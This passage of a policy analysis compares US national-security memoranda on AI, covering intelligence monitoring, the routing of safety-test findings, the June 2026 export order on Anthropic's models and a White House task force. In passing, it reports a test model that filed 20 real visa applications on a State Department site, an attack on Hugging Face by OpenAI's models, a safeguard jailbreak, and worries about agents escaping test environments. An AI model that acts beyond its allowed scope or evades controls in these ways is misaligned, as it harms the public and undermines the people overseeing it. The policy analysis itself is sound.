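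The government keeps classified the exact size of the office, the number of officers working on AI, the rank of AI theft in the priorities framework, and any list of weak points in the supply chain. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies missed the deadlines in Section 3.2, met them, or met them and then lost the people who knew how to continue the work.

### What Trump kept and what he added

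In NSPM-11, Trump gave the intelligence agencies two tasks that correspond to Biden's, one on help for companies (Section 4(c)) and one on foreign AI (Section 4(e)).

| Subject | NSM-25, October 2024 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign spying on US AI companies | Review intelligence priorities within 90 days | No separate review, but agencies may share threat intelligence with partner companies |
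| Other countries' AI | Classified annex on countering adversaries' use of it | Intelligence director must give priority to collecting and analysing it, with no deadline |
| Weak points in the supply chain | List within 180 days, then reduce the risks | No list in the public text |
| Help for developers | "Appropriate" assistance, with no agency in charge | Partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, through the NSA's AI Security Center |
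| Developments inside US companies | No collection task | No collection task |

Section 4(c) makes Biden's promise to developers more practical by naming the officials responsible and setting a deadline of 3 October 2026. The help could include sharing threat intelligence, vetting employees, protecting data centres and doing security research that companies cannot do alone. The White House also offers technical support similar to what defence contractors receive. Trump's text mentions distillation, which Biden's public text did not. Companies may prefer to keep such partnerships quiet, so a lack of announcements would be weak evidence that the agencies missed the deadline.

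The offer to help vet employees needs the most care. It could help a company notice a planted insider, but many of the industry's best researchers are immigrants, and they would probably face most of the suspicion. An agency that helps vet a company's staff also learns a lot about people who have never applied for a security clearance.

Section 4(e) is broader than anything in the public part of NSM-25. The director must give priority to foreign AI at every level, from chips to applications, and to foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American security or competitiveness. Read literally, this could include an ally's plans to regulate American companies. The State Department must also work out how to share the findings with allies.

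Of the three jobs that Biden divided up (dealing with developers, testing their models and monitoring foreign threats), monitoring changed least. The White House took over much of the work with developers from Commerce. Trump moved hacking tests into a new scheme and left nuclear, chemical and biological tests without a public order. Both presidents relied on the intelligence director and the NSA for monitoring, had them focus on foreign threats, and made companies' participation voluntary. Protecting American technology from China also had support in both parties. This judgement is based on the public orders, though, and Trump's annex could have changed more than they show. The staff cuts may also have mattered more than either text.

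### Who would warn the president about an American company

The Director of National Intelligence would be expected to tell the president if a Chinese laboratory built a model that could hack into power stations, but no official had a clear duty to find out and warn him if an American laboratory did the same. The leading AI companies are American, so the most important surprise in AI was likely to come from a laboratory that nobody had been told to monitor.

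Two provisions of NSM-25 came close to requiring the government to monitor AI companies. AISI had to summarise its test findings for the president each year, but it could test only what companies chose to share, and a company might use a model internally for months before any test. The Defense Department and ODNI also had to "seek to engage" with AI companies and investors to understand emerging capabilities, but this amounted to keeping in touch, which was useful mainly to agencies that wanted to buy something. Until Trump revoked it, Executive Order 14110 partly filled the gap by requiring developers to report training plans and test results to Commerce.

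Biden had good reasons not to give intelligence agencies the job of monitoring American AI companies. Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan issued in 1981 and which still governs the agencies, treats most companies incorporated in the United States as "United States persons". It bars agencies other than the FBI from collecting foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about these companies' domestic activities. The agencies may use public information and whatever a company agrees to share. These limits followed congressional investigations in the 1970s, which found that the CIA and the NSA had spied on Americans, including opponents of the Vietnam War.

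The risk of abuse is current as well as historical. Some current and former intelligence officials feared that Pulte would use his post against the president's enemies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. As a mortgage regulator, he had already opened fraud investigations into people Trump regarded as adversaries. The administration was then in a public dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon was trying to punish. An intelligence director with authority to monitor AI companies could have read Anthropic's internal messages.

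A reporting rule would avoid most of this, because companies would know what they were handing over and could challenge a demand in court. The administration moved partway towards one in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test, unable to load a practice form, had found the real one on a State Department website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them, but the episode became public months after the first application, and Anthropic itself reported it to the government.

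The leaders of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force responded that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They assigned Emil Michael of the Pentagon to design a system for laboratories to send the government "early warnings" of breaches, hacks and other problems, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff (ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its members), so a warning now passes through few people before it reaches the president.

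But their first meeting produced no new law or rule, and the accord that AI executives had signed with Trump in September was voluntary. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) notes that the force is relying on existing law, and Clayton has said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Michael is also an odd choice to receive the reports, since he has spoken publicly for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. A company in such a dispute might hesitate to describe its failures to him.

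Incident reports would also miss a laboratory that made rapid progress without accidents. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had welcomed CAISI's creation, proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). These disclosures would come closer to the warning a president needs, because AI that speeds up AI research could change what a company can do within months.

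Clayton now has two roles that the law keeps apart. As Director of National Intelligence, he leads agencies that may not spy on American companies' domestic business, and as head of the force, he asks the same companies what has gone wrong inside them. He called AI "a national security issue" in an interview quoted in *Trump expected to tap DNI Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Lotz and Curi, 2026). The arrangement is lawful as long as companies share information willingly and intelligence staff do not use the force to get around their own rules. The force's 120-day term began with its first meeting on 15 October and will end on 12 February 2027 unless Trump extends it.

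## Sharing test results and deciding what to do about them

Because Biden had divided the testing among several agencies, he also ordered them to pool their results. Section 3.3(f)(i) of the memorandum required every agency that ran or funded safety tests of AI systems to send the results to AISI within 30 days of finishing, as far as the rules on classified and controlled information allowed.

### The route a finding was supposed to take

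Suppose a company had given NNSA a new model on 1 August 2025 and planned to release it on 15 September. NNSA would have had 30 days, until 31 August, to finish its first evaluation, and another 30, until 30 September, to send AISI the result. If NNSA had used all of that time, AISI would not have learned of any danger until 15 days after the release.

Serious findings could be shared sooner, through the warnings that AISI had to pass on to developers. These did not have to wait 30 days, but the memorandum set no shorter deadline. AISI had no veto, so if the NSA judged a model dangerous and AISI's own testers disagreed, AISI still had to deliver the NSA's warning. The memorandum named no official to settle the disagreement first.

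AISI next had to report to the president each year, through the national security adviser. The report had to summarise every assessment AISI had run or received, say whether a fix had been necessary and how well it had worked, and judge whether the test methods were good enough. Checking a fix takes more work than reporting a danger, because the testers have to attack the repaired model again. Energy's yearly nuclear assessment went to the president by the same route. Since Biden required only one report a year, a finding from August 2025 might not have reached the president until July 2026. The adviser would presumably have told him sooner about anything alarming, but that was left to the adviser's judgement.

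The process ended there, and the developer was still free to release the model. Biden did not say what a president should do about a bad result. Presidents have powers they can use on AI companies. The Commerce Department can restrict exports, the Pentagon can refuse to buy, and Biden had already used the Defense Production Act to demand test results from developers. But he did not link any of these powers to test results in the memorandum, so an official who wanted to act on a bad result would have had to improvise.

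Some warnings might never have reached AISI. In Section 4.1(k), Biden told the Defense Department and ODNI to write procedures for sharing information among the armed forces and the intelligence agencies when a contractor's AI system showed risks to safety or security. If an Air Force unit noticed a dangerous fault in daily use, the agencies had to tell AISI only if a safety test had also found it, even when the same model was on sale to the public.

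### TRAINS and the group of chief AI officers

AISI set up its own way of working with the other testers. On 20 November 2024, 27 days after Biden signed the memorandum, NIST announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with AISI in the chair. The founding members were:

- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA
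- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health.

The members planned to write new tests and assess risks together, and to hold red-teaming exercises. Their subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, essential services and conventional military capabilities, the last of which Biden had not listed among the risks for AISI to test.

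NIST presented the taskforce as a way of carrying out the memorandum, but Biden had not ordered AISI to create it, which probably helped it survive. It outlasted the change of president and AISI's change of name, and more than 10 agencies were taking part by May 2026. Trump rescinded NSM-25 a month later, but that did not require the taskforce to close.

The taskforce does not appear to have published any report, benchmark or red-teaming result under its own name. Staff from several member agencies helped with the December 2024 test of OpenAI's o1, but AISI published that test jointly with its British counterpart. NIST mentioned in May 2026 that the agencies regularly give CAISI feedback through TRAINS, which suggests that people do use it. Informal contact works well when a tester needs a quick answer from a virologist, but it leaves few records that Congress or a later administration could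 use to check whether a warning got through.

The coordination group of chief AI officers that Biden had ordered in Section 6 had a similar-sounding purpose, but it dealt with AI on the government's own sensitive networks. The officers were to align their rules for developing, approving, buying and using these systems. They also had to form a committee on hiring AI experts by 22 January 2025 and report to the national security adviser by 24 October 2025 on how well the agencies' systems worked together.

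The two bodies' work would have overlapped little. TRAINS would have handled a commercial model that could help design a virus, and the chief AI officers would have handled a case where the Army and the CIA had bought AI systems that could not exchange data. Several departments sat on both bodies, so an official might have passed information between them, but AISI had no automatic seat in the chief AI officers' group. There is no public sign that the chief AI officers delivered their report.

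### The reports due in July 2025

Nine documents were due on 21 July 2025. Two were AISI's report and Energy's nuclear assessment. Biden also wanted detailed accounts of work under the memorandum, one each from the heads of the State, Defense, Commerce and Energy departments, ODNI, the US mission to the United Nations and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The CIA, the NSA and two other intelligence agencies were to contribute appendices.

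No public evidence shows that anyone wrote any of these reports, and there are some reasons to doubt that anyone did. USAID had stopped running aid programmes at the start of that month, as the Trump administration dismantled it. Marco Rubio was both Secretary of State and acting national security adviser, so he would have been responsible for both submitting the State Department's report and passing it to Trump. Two days after the deadline, the administration published its AI Action Plan, which recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks. NSM-25 already required that work, so the administration may not have been using the memorandum as a guide when it drafted the plan.

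But a short summary would have been easy to write, because CAISI and NNSA both had something to report. AISI had published two tests of new models in late 2024, and NNSA had been testing Claude for more than a year. The agency heads' accounts also had to cover the memorandum's classified annex, so they would probably have been partly secret.

The second round was due by 21 July 2026, more than six weeks after Trump rescinded the memorandum, so the reporting system ran at most once.

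### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

One week after the rescission, the government responded to a warning about an American model in a very different way from the one Biden had designed. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its more restricted Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a letter that both models were now under export controls. The controls applied to every location outside the United States and to foreign nationals inside it, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). They also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026).

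Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers late the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company did this to be sure of complying, and described the order as unprecedented. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The letter cited national security. Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible jailbreak of the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The Brennan Center wrote that another company had apparently alerted the department, and that the fear was of foreign adversaries exploiting the loophole.

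Commerce acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that matter to national security. Its export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic would have needed an individual licence before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere, according to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, an article on the cybersecurity news site HEAL Security. About two weeks later Anthropic regained permission to offer Mythos 5.

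| Step | Route in NSM-25 | Route in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the warning | A test by AISI or another agency | Apparently a tip from another company |
| Who told the developer | AISI | The Commerce Secretary |
| What the developer received | Findings and suggested remedies | A licence requirement, without detailed written support, according to Anthropic |
| Could the developer refuse? | Yes | Not lawfully, unless it got a licence or had the order overturned |
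| Who lost access | Nobody, unless the developer chose to withhold the model | Formally foreign nationals, in practice every customer |

NSM-25 was no longer in force, so Lutnick was not disobeying it. The classified hacking tests that Trump had ordered on 2 June did not exist yet and were due on 1 August, 50 days after the letter. The Brennan Center objected that the department had acted before the tests could begin. CAISI, which was part of Lutnick's own department, still had its testing agreement with Anthropic, but it is unclear whether its staff had tried the jailbreak before he signed the letter.

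Export law let the government compel a developer to act, which NSM-25 had not, and it worked within hours. But it was poorly suited to the danger, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality that evening, Americans could have kept using a model whose safeguards the government did not trust. The order also covered foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped repair the fault.

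Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, advised other AI developers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality. Axios described the order as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could eventually affect other laboratories. Trump had ruled out compulsory licensing under the testing section of Executive Order 14409, but Lutnick achieved a similar result under a different law.

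Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe model. According to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it wanted Congress to set up a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June order was based on a statute, but the government published no technical findings to support it.

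Acting this way can also give developers a reason to share less with CAISI. They had been giving it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, probably in part because CAISI could do nothing to them. But CAISI and the export office both answer to the Commerce Secretary, so a company might think a bad test result could become a licence requirement overnight. The fear of retaliation that the Brennan Center described pushes companies to share more.

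So far that fear seems to have been stronger. By early October, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all put their top models through the government's voluntary reviews, according to Curi, though this does not show how much they told the reviewers.

### Audits, accords and a task force

Curi's sources also said that the Commerce Department managed those reviews, even though Executive Order 14409 had given Commerce only the right to be consulted. The unpublished framework might explain this. On 9 September a coalition had asked Trump to release it, arguing in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the government should develop its rules for reviewing frontier models in the open. Without the text, a company or a member of Congress cannot easily tell which official makes the final decision on a finding.

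Trump then added a second system, based on the companies' own controls. On 29 September 2026 he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala). The signatories also differ from the five developers that have agreed to government tests. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISSI but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it without having testing agreements.

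On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Clayton. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). None of the four runs CAISSI, NNSA or CISA, although Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Trump did not say what powers the force would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted the next day.

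At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter and commissioned a report on AI's risks from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists three areas the report is to cover: cybersecurity and essential services, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The third area brings back the concern about AI acting on its own, which Lutnick had dropped from CAISI's list of risks in 2025. Nuclear risk is not a separate area. The council's members include David Sacks, whom Curi places among the officials most wary of new regulation.

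The force met the accord's signatories on 3 December and set dates, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists:

- **31 December 2026.** Each company will have formed an internal safety team and hired an outside auditor. It will also have announced how it will introduce controls to stop its models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- **31 January 2027.** Minimum standards for those controls will be in place. Each company "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it is keeping to the accord.

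The force's own term ends 12 days after the second date.

These milestones do not include sending the auditors' findings to any government agency. That reverses the principle of Biden's 30-day rule, which required even the NSA to share its findings with a civilian institute. According to ABC News, the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies' compliance.

Kupor's argument for relying on the companies, which Curi reports other officials share, is that independent audits and direct reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law, comparable to those of traditional government oversight. A company could face lawsuits and regulatory action if it told investors its models were under control while its own auditor was telling it otherwise. That puts real pressure on companies, but securities law protects people who buy shares. It does little for a hospital that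 a runaway model has broken into, and it mainly affects what a company says about a risk, not whether the company accepts the risk.

Companies can limit what an invited auditor reveals. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Its president, Chris Painter, told Congress that OpenAI had invited METR in and tightly controlled who could reach its unreleased models. He said METR could publish some findings, such as those about potentially catastrophic risks, but non-disclosure agreements covered other parts of the work (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, CyberScoop).

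Johnson's article was about a letter of 13 October from two senators, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds. They wanted CAISSI to lead the writing of measurable safety standards, including standards to keep AI agents from escaping the places where companies train and test models. They also wanted CAISSI, the Energy Department and its national laboratories to work with universities and other outside testers to test models for hacking, chemical and biological threats, and attempts to evade controls. CAISSI would need the budget and expertise to keep up, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

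Most of this would restore the division in NSM-25, adding outside testers and standards for the companies' own laboratories. The senators addressed the letter to Clayton and Kratsios but not to the commerce secretary, although CAISSI formally belongs to the Commerce Department. This suggests that they thought the White House was making the real decisions. The day before, a report had appeared that CAISSI's staff would start answering to Kratsios.

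Cantwell and Rounds wrote to Clayton again on 17 November, in a letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2026). They described a kind of finding that Biden's route had not been designed for. In October, AI had uncovered serious, decades-old flaws in PHP, software that millions of websites use. Telling the AI model's developer would not have fixed them, because thousands of organisations had to repair their own systems. The senators pointed out that testing and installing such repairs can take weeks or months, and asked the force to bring together AI developers, security companies, operators of essential services, NIST, CISA and the national laboratories to speed this up.

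The force has started to handle findings itself. At the December meeting, its members and the companies repeated "the government's assessment" that AI companies' recent cryptography discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". NIST writes the government's cryptographic standards, and under NSM-25 its AI institute would probably have delivered that message.

### A coordinator or a responsible agency

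The events of June make a fair case for putting the White House in charge. The response to one jailbreak involved the Commerce Department, the Treasury and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. According to Axios, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. CAISI could not have settled that argument, because a Cabinet secretary has no reason to obey it. Officials close to the president can also choose among several remedies, such as export controls, contract terms or an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, whereas a single agency would tend to use the one it has.

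But a White House task force is poorly suited to keeping track of findings, because its four leaders all have other jobs and its term is short. Its members are also divided. Curi describes one camp, around Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, that favours some oversight, and another, including Michael and Sacks, that is wary of slowing development. While that dispute continues, they will probably judge test results partly by whom the results help. The Brennan Center also worries about outside influence, since several developers have given large sums to Trump or to projects connected with him and can make their case to him directly.

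A named agency would do better at the routine parts of the job, such as logging each warning, retesting a model after a repair, and telling Congress what happened. The Associated Press report on ABC News compares AI with cars. Congress gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration the authority to crash-test cars, publish the data and set national standards. The Brennan Center argues that only Congress could set up and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them.

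Kupor replies that any fixed set of rules would soon be out of date and have unintended consequences. He has a point about technical thresholds. Trump's classified standard for hacking ability will need constant revision, and Congress could not keep up. The objection is much weaker against a law that specifies who receives a finding, who must answer it and within how many days, because those rules would not go out of date each time a company released a better model.

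The two approaches could work together. CAISI, or the national laboratories on classified subjects, could establish the facts and report them to the developer in writing. A named official with legal authority could then decide what the company must do, and the White House could step in when departments disagreed. Under this arrangement, Anthropic might still have lost access to its models for two weeks in June, but it would have known what the government had found, and CAISI's testers could have checked the fix.

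Kupor has suggested that the force may recommend splitting AI regulation among different agencies, although he thinks it is too early to say. That would bring back the problem Biden left unsolved, unless the recommendation also specifies which of them can act when a test goes badly.
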